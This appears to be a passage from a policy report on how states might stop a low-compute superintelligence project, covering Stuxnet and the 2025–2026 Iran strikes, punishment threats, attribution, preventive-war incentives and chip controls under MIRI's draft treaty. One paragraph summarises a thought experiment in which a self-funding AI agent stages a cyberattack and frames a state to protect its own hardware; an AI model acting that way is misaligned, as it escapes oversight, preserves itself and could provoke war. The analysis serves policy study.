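Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at one plant in late 2009 or early 2010, about 11.5% of the plant's peak of 8,692. Attributing this to the Stuxnet worm is an inference, but a good one, because speeds written into the worm's code closely match those of Iran's centrifuges. Officials close to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) told Albright and his colleagues that up to 10% of such centrifuges could fail in a normal year. Stuxnet may have done about as much damage as a year or so of ordinary failures.

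How much time Iran lost to Stuxnet is disputed. American officials have claimed 18 months to two years, according to *Stuxnet*, an article in Inquiries Journal. Barzashka (2013) argues in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?* that the evidence for any serious effect is circumstantial and that the attack may have benefited Iran overall.

Production figures make the larger claims hard to believe. The plant's output of low-enriched uranium rose during the months when the centrifuges broke, and Iran's stockpile grew from 839 to 8,271 kilograms between 2008 and 2013, according to the Cato Institute. Still, the stockpile might have grown faster without the worm, and Albright and colleagues point out that the machines were producing far less than their design allowed. They called the effect significant in a follow-up reported in Dawn's *Stuxnet rattled Iran but atom work goes on* (2011), but accepted that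 enriched uranium had continued to accumulate. Albright and Andrea Stricker later judged in *David Albright's Blog* that Iran had largely recovered, though the attack might have delayed the plant's expansion and the arrival of better centrifuges.

The operation seems most likely to have caused a modest delay, even though the plant's address was public and the attackers apparently knew more about its equipment than the IAEA did.

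Stuxnet suggests one way to attack a project without finding it first. The worm infected many computers but was designed to act only where it recognized its target. An intelligence agency could try tampering with widely used AI software in a similar way, so that it quietly ruins any training run using the dangerous method. Small teams rely heavily on standard chips and shared code, so this might work better against them than searching for their building. But the agency would have to know how to recognize the method in operation, and a careful team could check its software and test its results on a second system. If the tampering also damaged harmless projects, somebody would probably discover it.

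### Iran since June 2025

Iran is the most recent test. The attackers had great advantages there because they had studied the main sites for years and inspectors had regularly visited those sites. Israel began bombing on June 13, 2025. On June 22, American aircraft dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, while cruise missiles hit the nuclear complex at Isfahan.

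In 2012, Fuhrmann and Kreps gave three reasons to doubt that such strikes would work well. Iran had spread its program over many facilities, unlike Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007. It might have secret sites, like the one it once hid near the city of Qom. It also had the scientists and engineers to rebuild without much foreign help. Fuhrmann and Kreps thought an attack unlikely, partly because Iran and Israel had never fought a direct war. That changed in 2024, when the two countries exchanged missile and air attacks.

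The June strikes badly damaged the known enrichment plants. In a leaked early assessment, the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the strikes had set the program back by a few months, but the Pentagon said in July that the delay was one to two years.

The IAEA estimated that just before the attack Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. Iran could store it in canisters small enough to move by truck. After the strikes, Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA, and at the end of 2025 inspectors still had not returned to the bombed enrichment sites or verified where the uranium was. The agency's head, Rafael Grossi, thought most of it was probably still at the damaged sites, especially Isfahan. The agency also could not account for all the centrifuges Iran had built, so it could not rule out a small enrichment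 plant elsewhere.

On February 28, 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again and began a wider war. They had aims besides stopping the nuclear program, but a second attack after only eight months suggests that they did not think the first had stopped it for good. When the war began, nobody outside Iran could say with confidence how much of the uranium Iran could still recover, or how quickly it could turn that uranium into a weapon.

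Iran's case offers some support for repeated sabotage. An attacker that controls the air can return when the target rebuilds, and Iran had not tested a nuclear weapon when the second attack came. Braut-Hegghammer had warned in International Security that repeated strikes were unlikely to be a lasting solution, and that attacking a state as advanced as Iran could make it more determined to get a bomb. It is too early to say whether she was right about Iran's intentions. More clearly, bombing the plants left the attackers less able to see what remained.

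In a low-compute project, the equivalent of the missing uranium would be the training method and a recent copy of the weights, which, unlike uranium, can be duplicated and stored in several places.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Nuclear programs are easier to sabotage than a low-compute AI system would be, because a bomb needs material that is scarce and slow to produce. During the Second World War, Germany's nuclear project relied on heavy water from a single Norwegian plant. Germany had no good substitute, so the Allies had several chances to disrupt the supply. Fuhrmann recounts that commandos failed to destroy the plant in 1942 and that an air raid in November 1943 set back production by a few months. When the Germans tried to ship the remaining heavy water out of Norway in 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry carrying it.

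A small AI team could replace its chips and weights far more easily than Iraq could replace the Osirak reactor, which Israel bombed in 1981. France refused to rebuild the reactor, and Fuhrmann and Kreps count this loss of foreign help as an indirect benefit of such attacks. A strike would do less to cut an AI team off from its suppliers, and a team that already had spare chips would not depend on them.

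There would also be less time to intervene. Iraq needed a decade after Osirak to approach a bomb, which gave the rest of the world many opportunities to stop it. A low-compute training run might take a year, so most of it would fit in the eight months between the two attacks on Iran.

Reiter notes that Iraq, North Korea and Iran all learned from the attack on Osirak and began to scatter and conceal their facilities. A study of attacks leaves out states that never started a program because they feared an attack, so sabotage may have deterred more programs than such a study shows. But states already determined to build nuclear weapons mostly hid their work instead of abandoning it, even though mines, reactors and enrichment plants are expensive to hide.

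An AI project that needs little computing power might be more fragile than a nuclear program in one respect, because the difficult part could be an idea that only a few people understand. The basic physics of a nuclear bomb has been widely known for decades, and most of the difficulty is in getting the material and building the device. After Iraq lost a reactor, it was able to put thousands of scientists to work on another route. Even so, Saddam thought one physicist important enough to bring back from detention, and Israel may have been behind several killings of engineers who worked for Iraq. An AI team of five might not recover from losing the only member who knows why the method works, unless that person had explained it to someone else or written it down.

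## Could states threaten wider punishment instead of sabotage?

A government that can't find a hidden AI project can still threaten things it can find, such as the host country's trade, power plants or leaders. Hendrycks and colleagues already include such threats at the top of their proposed escalation ladder. These threats might deter a weak state that expects others to discover its project. They are much less likely to stop a nuclear power or a team with little to lose, and they could start a war over a project that doesn't exist.

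### How large would the penalty have to be?

Sabotage alone deters only if its chance of success exceeds V / (V + L), where V is the developer's gain from success and L its loss from failure. Now add a penalty P, which other states impose once someone exposes the project, and suppose that the punishment also forces the developer to give up. The threat then deters when

q > V / (V + L + P)

Here q is the chance that someone exposes the project before it is finished. If V is 1,000 times L, the penalty changes the required chance as follows:

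| Penalty P | Chance of exposure needed to deter |
|---|---|
| None | 99.9% |
| Equal to V | 50% |
| 9 times V | 10% |
| 99 times V | 1% |

A large penalty makes up for the low price of the hardware, because L hardly matters once P is big. Punishment also makes the search easier, because the punishing state has to prove who is responsible but doesn't need to know where the hardware is. A defector who knows which ministry pays for the project could provide enough proof.

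But P has to be comparable to V. A government that expects superintelligence to bring it global dominance probably wouldn't give that up to protect its exports. The formula also holds only if punishment ends the project. If the developer accepts the punishment and finishes anyway, going ahead is worth about V − qP, so the threat deters only when q exceeds V / P, and a penalty smaller than V fails even if exposure is certain.

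Governments have few proven penalties of the right size. Delaney mentions sanctions, export controls and proxy wars as forms of pressure outside AI. *Against racing to AGI* suggests severe economic sanctions as a baseline for enforcing AI agreements, but finds few concrete proposals for methods strong enough to work.

Some attacks are so broad that they might hit the project even if no one has located it. Delaney describes nuclear detonations high above the United States, whose electromagnetic pulse would damage the power grid and electronics over a wide area and could set AI back by years. But a small project would be among the easiest things to protect, since 75 chips fit in a shielded room with a diesel generator, so hospitals and water systems would suffer far more than the developer.

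### Proving who is responsible

William Lynn, then the US deputy secretary of defense, observed in 2010 that a missile comes with a return address and a computer virus generally doesn't. A hidden training run is also hard to trace, so a state threatening punishment may not know whom to punish.

Hendrycks and Khoja write that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a developer even if nobody could tell who carried it out. That is true of sabotage, where the attacker only has to know what to break. But a state that switches to punishment has to connect the project to a particular government, company or person.

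A state that wants broad sanctions also has to convince other countries. But publishing its best evidence might expose an informant or reveal how the training method works.

Even if a state found the hardware, it might not know who was responsible. Engineers from one country could rent servers in a second through a shell company in a third, without any of the three governments knowing about the project.

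Someone could also fake the evidence. Nuclear strategists have long worried that a third party might deliberately provoke a war between two nuclear states. Panda (2026), in *Self-Sovereign AI and Catalytic Nuclear War*, considers the possibility that the third party is an AI agent that earns money to pay for its own compute. Such an agent might stage a cyberattack and blame it on one of two states that threaten its hardware. During a crisis, a government that discovered the agent might also wrongly conclude that its adversary controlled it.

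Panda presents this as a thought experiment, but humans could do something similar more easily. An exile group or a rival state could rent a few servers in the country it wanted to harm, run suspicious software on them, and tip off a foreign intelligence agency.

Mistakes of this kind weaken deterrence as well as hurting innocent people. Deterrence depends on how much more likely a government is to be punished if it runs a project than if it doesn't. If guilty governments face a 50% chance of punishment and innocent ones a 20% chance, only the difference of 30 percentage points gives a government a reason to hold back.

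### Threatening a nuclear power

In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, political scientist James Fearon argues that before nuclear weapons, a conflict between major powers resembled a wrestling match, which the stronger side could win even if it cared less. He says a conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war, so the side that cares more can outbid a much stronger opponent.

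His example is North Korea, which has about 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy. The United States has thousands more nuclear warheads, but they have not noticeably helped it make North Korea stop developing its own.

Escalating threats over superintelligence could be particularly dangerous because both sides might think their survival was at stake. A government that feared extinction would also have to convince the developer's government that it was sincere, which would be difficult because a leader who only wanted to keep a technological lead would say the same things.

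In another chapter, Karl Mueller of RAND discusses the credibility of punishment, mainly for deterring attacks on AI projects, but much of his reasoning also applies to deterring the projects themselves. Even a small chance of nuclear retaliation can deter a massive attack, but below some level of provocation the threat stops being believable. Running a secret server room that has not yet harmed anyone is probably below that level. Threats of smaller punishments are more believable, especially if leaders commit themselves in public, but Mueller notes that American and Russian leaders have repeatedly failed to carry out such threats over the past decade.

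An obvious smaller punishment is to destroy the country's large data centers. Mueller suggests that a state losing the AI race might accept an exchange of attacks in which it lost less than its rival did. A state with a secret low-compute system might accept an exchange that was worse for it than that, because it could lose its whole commercial AI industry and still finish the project that mattered.

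### Would success protect the developer?

A developer may believe it won't suffer the punishment for long. Mazarr argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that a state which reaches superintelligence before its rivals attack will be able to prevent the attack. If so, the threat gives the developer a reason to hurry.

This is a bigger problem for sanctions than for missiles, because sanctions do their damage over years. Suppose the full penalty, P, is nine times V but takes ten years to accumulate, and the developer will finish in one year and escape the rest. It then expects to suffer only a tenth of P, so the chance of exposure needed to deter it rises from 10% to about 53%.

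Fearon's chapter gives a reason to doubt that success would offer so much protection. He argues that even an attacker with superintelligence could not reliably destroy all of a nuclear power's weapons in a first strike. The attacker would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombers at once, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. He also argues that the attacker could not build a perfect defense, because an opponent can use decoys, unpredictable flight paths, or bombs smuggled into the attacker's country in advance.

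If Fearon is right, deterrence is easier, because nuclear powers could still punish a developer after it succeeded, and the developer would gain less from success if it couldn't safely conquer them. But Fearon admits that he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, and Mueller stresses that decisions will depend on what leaders believe about AI. A team that expects its system to make it invulnerable won't be deterred by the threat of punishment, even if it is wrong.

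### Stopping work that has already started

If a low-compute breakthrough already exists, some projects may be under way before anyone issues a threat. Using threats to make them stop is compellence, which Schelling thought was harder than deterrence. Many scholars share this view, according to Sechser's *Militarized Compellent Threats*, which presents a dataset of compellent threats made between 1918 and 2001.

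Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann later used 210 of these threats to test whether nuclear weapons make threats more effective. They counted a threat as a success if the target gave in without the challenger having to use force, as the Arms Control Association's *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats* explains. Nuclear states succeeded no more often than other states. Their explanation is that compellent threats work best when the challenger could seize the disputed object or carry out the threat without much harm to itself. Neither condition holds for a hidden AI project in a nuclear-armed country.

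Downes and Glaser (*Compelling with the Bomb*, 2024) are somewhat more optimistic about nuclear threats, but still found that such threats succeeded in only about 30% of cases. They expect a state to do better if it can inflict far more nuclear damage than its opponent can and the opponent did not account for this when the crisis began.

These figures show that powerful states often fail to get what they demand, but they don't give the odds of stopping an AI project. The data leave out governments that gave in before anyone made a demand, and successful deterrence often leaves no event to record, so nobody can compare the two success rates directly.

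Trying sanctions before threatening force may make the threat less effective. The Stimson Center's *Military Coercion and US Foreign Policy* found that American military threats were less likely to work when sanctions were already in place, and less likely still when the United States added sanctions after the military pressure had begun. It suggests that targets see sanctions as a sign that Washington doesn't want to fight. Another explanation is that governments impose sanctions on the most stubborn targets, which would have resisted anyway.

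A government that gave in would also struggle to prove it had stopped. When Libya abandoned its nuclear program in 2003, it let American and British teams fly centrifuge parts and weapon designs out of the country. A government could hand over 75 chips in the same way, but it couldn't show that it had no second set or that its engineers had kept no copy of the method. If it expects the suspicion and punishment to continue even after it stops, it has little reason to stop.

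### Making host governments answerable

Some developers own almost nothing that a foreign state can threaten. Fearon observes that if AI gave everyone the ability to make deadly pathogens, more than one of the world's 8 billion people would try. A small group that believes it is about to save or rule the world may be equally hard to deter. A government already under heavy sanctions has little trade left to lose.

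If a private group is developing the AI, the natural alternative is to threaten the government of the country where the group works. That government controls the police and has territory and revenue to lose.

The clearest precedent is the American ultimatum to the Taliban in 2001. The UN Security Council had demanded in 1999 that the Taliban, who ruled most of Afghanistan, surrender Osama bin Laden, and had imposed sanctions when they refused. Nine days after the attacks of September 11, President George W. Bush told them to hand over al-Qaeda's leaders and open its camps to American inspection, or share the terrorists' fate. The Taliban asked for evidence and refused. The United States began bombing on October 7, and the Taliban had lost their last major city by December.

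This case met almost all the conditions for a threat of punishment to work. The attackers' identity was fairly clear, the host government had no nuclear weapons, and it stood to lose power if it refused. The ultimatum still failed, and bin Laden escaped.

The threat may have worked better on Pakistan, which had supported the Taliban and switched to helping the United States within days. But American forces eventually found bin Laden there, in a house near the country's main military academy. An AI team that escaped across a border in the same way could carry its model's weights and its method on a portable drive.

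Sanctions have sometimes made a government hand people over. In 1999, Libya surrendered two suspects in the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland, but this was seven years after the Security Council imposed sanctions. A low-compute training run might take only a year.

Security Council Resolution 1540 is a less confrontational model. The Council adopted it unanimously in April 2004, soon after the discovery that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had run a network selling nuclear technology. It obliges every state, including those that never signed the relevant treaties, to do three things:

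- give no support to non-state groups that seek nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- pass and enforce laws against such activity
- control the materials that these groups would need

A similar resolution on AI could require governments to outlaw dangerous training, investigate suspected projects and report what they find. Governments could then no longer use the common excuse that private AI research on their territory was legal. The resolution would also help states that want to cooperate but have no relevant laws.

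Resolution 1540 is weaker as a threat. It sets no automatic penalty for states that ignore it, and its committee relies mainly on national reports and offers of assistance. Each of the Security Council's five permanent members has nuclear weapons and a veto, so the United States or China could veto any attempt to punish it for a project on its own soil.

A host government that searches hard might also decide to keep what it finds. A factory making nerve gas for terrorists has little value to most governments, but a method for building superintelligence with a roomful of chips could be worth more than anything else they own. Foreign pressure could then turn a private project into a government project. If the host agreed, other governments could reduce this temptation by sending inspectors with the local police.

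### Is the threat self-defense?

One objection to MAIM is that a developer loses its program whether it gives in or gets attacked. Wider punishment answers this objection by adding a further loss for refusing, but it strengthens several other objections.

Mazarr and his RAND colleagues Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller set these out in a March 2025 commentary, *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage*. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also doubted that either would have good enough intelligence to justify a war. In their view, each side would study the other "with an intensity verging on paranoia," and the result could be "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror."

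They also called the threat to sabotage a rival's AI "unilateral and coercive." Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this mistakes self-defense for aggression. They see the state pursuing total dominance as the aggressor, and the rivals threatening its project as trying to preserve a balance of power. They say the threat could be proportionate and expect international norms to become more accepting of it, much as people came to accept nuclear deterrence, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

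The reply is somewhat convincing when a state is openly trying to dominate the world. It is less convincing for a hidden low-compute project, because outsiders may not know whether the team wants dominance, profit or a scientific result. The self-defense argument also supports sabotage better than wider punishment. Destroying a dangerous machine removes the danger, but cutting off a country's food imports or bombing its ports removes it only if the country's leaders give in. Mueller also points out that a war to preempt an imminent attack may be legal, while a merely preventive war usually isn't.

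The self-defense argument doesn't address the concern about stability in the RAND commentary, because two governments can each believe they are defending themselves and still start a war over a misunderstanding.

### The incentive to strike early

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon gave an influential account of why a state might attack a rival that has done nothing to it yet. War harms both sides, so both should normally prefer a deal. But if one side is about to become much stronger, it can't credibly promise to keep today's deal once it has the power to demand a better one. The declining side may then prefer to fight while it still has a chance of winning.

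A suspected superintelligence project could create a severe version of this problem. Let r be the probability that the project is real, D the harm if it succeeds, s the chance that an attack stops it, and W the cost of the attack, including retaliation. Attacking looks worthwhile when

r > W / (sD)

Suppose, for illustration, that D is 20 times the cost of a limited strike. If a strike had a 90% chance of destroying a known site, a government would need only very weak evidence to attack, enough to think there was a 6% chance that the project was real.

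If the site is hidden and the strike has only a 10% chance of stopping the project, the government would need to be at least 50% sure. So hiding a project weakens the case for a limited strike, but it can strengthen the case for a larger war. If an invasion had a W five times as large but a 70% chance of ending the project, it would look worthwhile to a government that was only 36% sure. A government that was 40% sure would therefore reject the limited strike and choose the invasion. Against a nuclear power, W would be so large that neither option would be worthwhile unless D was close to the end of the country or of humanity.

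The 2003 invasion of Iraq shows how badly a government can judge r. The American case for war relied partly on an Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who said that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories. He had made this up. Iraq could not prove before the invasion that it had no banned weapons, and the United States found no stockpiles of them afterward.

Time pressure makes such errors more likely. A government that waits for better evidence may not get it until the training run has finished. Desperation can also push a state into a disastrous war. Mueller's example is Japan in 1941. The United States cut off most of Japan's oil that summer in response to Japanese expansion in Asia, and Japan attacked Pearl Harbor in December instead of backing down.

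Mazarr thinks leaders will feel little of this pressure, because superintelligence will emerge through many small steps and unevenly across fields. He accepts that a single, profound threshold could change this. A breakthrough that suddenly let anyone with a few dozen chips train a dangerous system might be such a threshold.

Guest (2026) proposes that the United States protect itself from preventive attack by showing that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. Delaney suggests doing this by building AI systems that refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and that block attempts to train replacements without this rule. But he doubts that any promise a state makes beforehand would bind it once it had gained a decisive advantage, a problem Fearon described in 1995.

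Inspectors could in principle check compliance with such a rule, but only in systems that their owners disclose. A promise not to misuse superintelligence also doesn't reassure a rival whose main fear is that the developer will lose control of it.

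## Could states control the chips instead?

Rules about chips apply to everyone who owns enough chips, so governments could enforce the rules without first finding which country or building is hiding a dangerous project. They would probably work well against a developer that needs thousands of chips, and with difficulty against one that needs about a hundred. They would do very little if a gaming computer were enough. The biggest practical obstacle is that manufacturers have already sold tens of millions of AI chips.

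### Records, locks and licenses

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced AI chips like enriched uranium, mainly to keep them away from terrorists and small hostile states. Under their licensing scheme, a seller would tell the authorities about the chips, the buyer, and any transfers the buyer planned. Owners would report every later resale or move. Officials would visit to check the chips' locations against the records, and would watch owners destroy any chips that no longer worked.

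Because owners can lie between visits, they also propose security features inside the chips. Manufacturers could add many of these by updating the firmware, the low-level software that controls the hardware:

- Location checks: the chip exchanges signals with several servers in known places, and the delays show roughly where it is. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within a millisecond must be less than 150 kilometers away. The method is accurate to tens or hundreds of kilometers, which is usually enough to identify the country.
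- Expiring licenses: the chip regularly needs a new digital signature from an authority, and stops working without one.
- Limits on connections: the chip works only with other chips on an approved list, which makes it harder to assemble a secret cluster.
- Restricted modes: the chip runs finished models but refuses to train new ones without permission.

Expiring licenses look the most useful against a low-compute system, because the authority could switch off a chip without finding it. It would only have to stop renewing licenses for chips whose owners can't account for them. Location checks would help less, because they could show that 75 chips are somewhere in the right country but not which building they are in or what they are being used for.

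These features are not ready. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop versions that could resist a capable government cheating in secret, though weaker ones might take only months. Owners of existing chips could decline the update. Adding the features to those chips might take another year or two, but only if governments already knew where the chips were.

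Someone would also have to hold the keys. China would not want its data centers to depend on a signature that Washington could withhold, and the United States would not want its own to depend on Beijing. Scher and colleagues suggest locks that need approval from several governments, but each of those governments could then shut down the others' chips.

The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defense think tank, objects to the whole approach, calling it a category error to treat AI as a class of weapons that states can count and cap. It argues that AI is a general-purpose capability and that countries compete over its inputs, such as chips, factories, talent and energy. But governments already monitor the inputs to nuclear weapons, and the IAEA watches more than 700 declared nuclear sites. The objection is stronger when applied to how chips are used, because a chip that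 could train a dangerous system could also run a chatbot, whereas highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses. Inspectors would therefore have to check how owners use their chips as well as count them.

### MIRI's draft agreement

The most detailed plan for controlling hardware is the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues at MIRI. The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join, and a technical body would run the monitoring. The rules for a training run would depend on its total compute:

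| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | The developer hands over its code, data and compute estimate, and uses only approved methods. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both agree before it starts. |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from special exemptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |

A stricter ceiling of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of models that existed before the agreement. Developers have already published the weights of many of these models, so governments could not stop people from using them but could try to prevent major improvements.

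Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit a model's capabilities, but nobody can confidently predict those before training it. They chose a limit of 10^24 FLOP instead because it seemed safe with the methods of 2025 and left some room for better ones. This is fairly strict, since DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and between 50 and 100 models had passed the limit by mid-2025.

The hardware rules are meant to stop anyone from ignoring the training rules. Any cluster faster than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a registered facility that inspectors could visit. Chips would count as one cluster if they were in the same place, had very fast connections, or worked on the same job. In 2026 Rahman proposed adding a limit on memory, which determines how large a model a cluster can hold. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so a limit on speed alone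 would be too lenient for them. The draft now includes a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the total for 16 H100s.

Companies could keep their large data centers and still run existing models there. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a registered site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do, or governments could offer to buy the chips. If a member broke the rules, the coalition's leaders could order it to give up hardware. As a last resort, members could seize or destroy clusters, including those of countries that never joined, so the agreement still relies on sabotage against anyone who refuses to cooperate.

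Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, suggested a lower hardware limit in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They would let people own up to eight of the most advanced GPUs of 2024 without international monitoring. Scher and colleagues accept that their own limit might have to fall to eight, but they expect each reduction to make enforcement harder.

### What if the ceiling is too high?

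The 10^24 FLOP ceiling equals the middle brain-based estimate of the compute needed to train a capable scientist. This is a coincidence, since Scher and colleagues based the ceiling on language models. If the estimate is right, the ceiling has no safety margin. The list of approved methods would provide some protection, because inspectors could reject an unfamiliar learning algorithm even in a run below the ceiling.

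Scher and colleagues calculate how long clusters of different sizes would take to reach each threshold, and when governments could expect to have registered them all:

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Registered by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
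| 1 | 117 days | 32 years | Never |

These times assume that H100s run at 50% of their top speed and use a less precise kind of arithmetic, which they perform about twice as fast. At that rate, about 32 H100s, rather than the 75 estimated earlier, could perform 10^24 operations in a year. Either cluster would exceed the limit of 16.

If the true requirement is instead 100 times lower, at 10^22 FLOP (the bottom of the brain-based range), sixteen H100s would finish the training in about a week. They could repeat it 50 times in a year if the first attempts failed. The owner would not have to register the chips, and a run just below 10^22 FLOP would not need anyone's approval. The hardware rules would therefore do almost nothing to stop the training.

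If waiting would be dangerous, the head of the technical body could lower the training ceiling and the cluster limit immediately, although the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. Under the current rules, the largest unregistered cluster needs two years to reach the ceiling. But to keep that margin with a ceiling of 10^22 FLOP, registration would have to start at 0.16 H100-equivalents, about the speed of one Nvidia RTX 4090, a gaming card released in 2022.

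A lower limit like the one Yudkowsky and Soares suggest would make little difference. With eight H100s, reaching 10^22 FLOP would take 15 days instead of seven.

The same problem would develop gradually if methods kept improving at their usual pace. Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. The limit of 16 H100s would therefore have to fall to about five after one year, two after two years, and 0.2 after four. Halving the limit would offset less than eight months of progress. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and they doubt that governments could monitor those computers or would be right to try.

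The rules look much better if training the system requires 10^26 FLOP, the top of the brain-based range. That is a hundred times the ceiling, and 16 H100s would take about 200 years to do it.

### How many chips are there?

Epoch AI estimates that manufacturers had sold AI chips equivalent to about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025, and that about 16 million of those were running. *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Emberson) estimates that the total has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, while *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (Li) puts growth at 2.6-fold for the latest year measured. At the lower rate, the total would reach about 50 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Broadcom, which supplies Google's AI chips, shipped about 2 million in the third quarter alone, according to *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (Josh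 You).

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the compute sold since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China. An agreement between those two governments could therefore cover most of the world's AI chips fairly quickly. But the 29% outside the five companies amounts to about 5.8 million H100-equivalents, enough for 77,000 clusters of 75.

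These totals leave out gaming hardware, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts only chips designed for AI. The market research firm Jon Peddie Research estimated that about 35 million desktop graphics cards shipped in 2024. If people keep a card for four years, roughly 140 million are in use. The fastest have a sixth or more of an H100's speed, but most are much slower. If the average card has a twentieth of an H100's speed, gaming cards add about 7 million H100-equivalents, spread over more than 100 million computers.

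MIRI's rules would cover a warehouse full of gaming cards, because the draft counts any hardware that owners can effectively use for AI. They would not cover an ordinary gaming computer, a university laboratory with one or two H100 servers, or a small company with a few high-end workstations. Exempting these machines seems sensible as long as they can't train anything dangerous. If they can, a rule that covered them would apply to a large part of the world's population.

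### Why stopping production isn't enough

New chips are easier to control than old ones because few companies can make them. Scher and colleagues write that TSMC in Taiwan makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, that two or three companies dominate the special memory AI chips need, and that only ASML in the Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Under the draft, inspectors would follow each AI chip from the factory to a registered data center. Any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the coalition's leaders could cap total production.

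Without an agreement, a state could try to cut off the chip supply by force. Hendrycks and colleagues mention insiders tampering with chip factories. In the strike simulation described earlier, attacks on the supply chain delayed AI far longer than one round of strikes on data centers.

Cutting the chip supply works against large systems because their developers need ever more chips. The compute used in the largest training runs has been growing about fivefold a year. If better methods also make each operation three times as useful every year, developers' effective compute grows 15-fold a year. Suppose a dangerous system is five years away at that pace. If training runs stopped growing but methods kept improving at the same rate, the system would be about 12 years away. A freeze on chip production could therefore delay it by around seven years.

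For a system that needs 75 H100s, it would gain almost nothing. The chips sold by the end of 2025 could fill more than 260,000 clusters of that size. The chips would also last for years. Epoch AI thinks many from 2023 or earlier are still in service. If a tenth of them failed each year and nobody made any more, the equivalent of 7 million H100s would remain after a decade.

The same problem limits the value of building licenses into new chips. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If the total stock grows 2.6-fold a year, today's chips will make up only 6% of it in three years, but a developer that needs 75 chips could still use old ones, however many new ones exist.

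### Finding the chips already sold

Article V of the draft gives governments 120 days to find and register every cluster over the limit. In the appendix, however, Scher and colleagues expect governments to find the largest sites on the first day and those with more than 100 H100-equivalents within 100 days, but allow two years for clusters of 16 to 100. At the speed they assume, 75 H100s would reach 10^24 FLOP in about five months. A project that began when the agreement took effect could therefore finish long before governments were expected to find it.

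Satellites and electricity records are little help in finding clusters this small. Governments would instead have to require owners to report their chips, compare those reports with sales records, and pay owners who surrendered hardware. Police could also pose as buyers or sellers to catch illegal traders. These methods depend heavily on the local government. If that government were running the secret project, outsiders would have to rely mainly on sales records, informants and knowledge of the black market. Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably already brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China.

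Registration would still make secret projects slower and more expensive. It could also make informants much more useful, because a person who saw an unregistered cluster would know it was illegal without having to understand what it was computing.

The agreement would probably help most at large data centers, where a short dangerous run could otherwise fit between ordinary jobs. Under the draft, inspectors would monitor these sites continuously, using cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and records of each job. They would rerun some jobs to check the records. They could also limit the speed of connections between chips. Training currently needs much faster connections than inference, so a company with slow connections could serve customers but not train large models. A new learning method might not need fast connections, and inspectors would then have to rely more on the records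 or have the owner switch the chips off.

### What can inspectors prove?

The draft handles suspected undeclared sites with an idea from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. Any member of the Convention can request a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.

The Convention's routine inspections have worked well for sites that governments admit to having, but its challenge inspections, which are meant to find hidden sites, remain largely untested. Members declared 97 chemical weapons production facilities, and inspectors have verified the destruction of most of them. No member requested a challenge inspection in the first 25 years. Governments may have feared the embarrassment of finding nothing, or a request in return.

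MIRI's version would be faster, since a country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, but it would be easier to block. A challenge inspection would need the agreement of every member of the Executive Council, which at first would be only the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection on its own soil. This is a serious flaw if the main worry is a secret project run by one of them, though a state that refused would attract suspicion.

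The draft also allows only 20 challenge inspections per country each year. In the earlier example, an intelligence agency had a list of about 100 suspected sites, probably including the guilty one. If all of them were in one country, 20 inspections would find the guilty site only about a fifth of the time, and covering the whole list would take about 100. That many inspections would be feasible because inspectors can act on much weaker evidence than a saboteur can, since visiting the wrong office causes some inconvenience while bombing it could start a war.

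Inspectors who reach the right room still have to work out what the chips are doing, and the owner may have legitimate secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest using AI inspectors, which would examine the code and commands at the site and report only whether the owner was following the rules, so foreign officials would never see the code. They add that this could help in the far future, when AI development needs less computing power or less centralization.

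An AI system could inspect hundreds of thousands of small clusters, far more than human inspectors could check. But both governments would have to trust the system, and someone would still have to connect it to every relevant machine. It would make inspections less intrusive, but it would not help find undeclared clusters.

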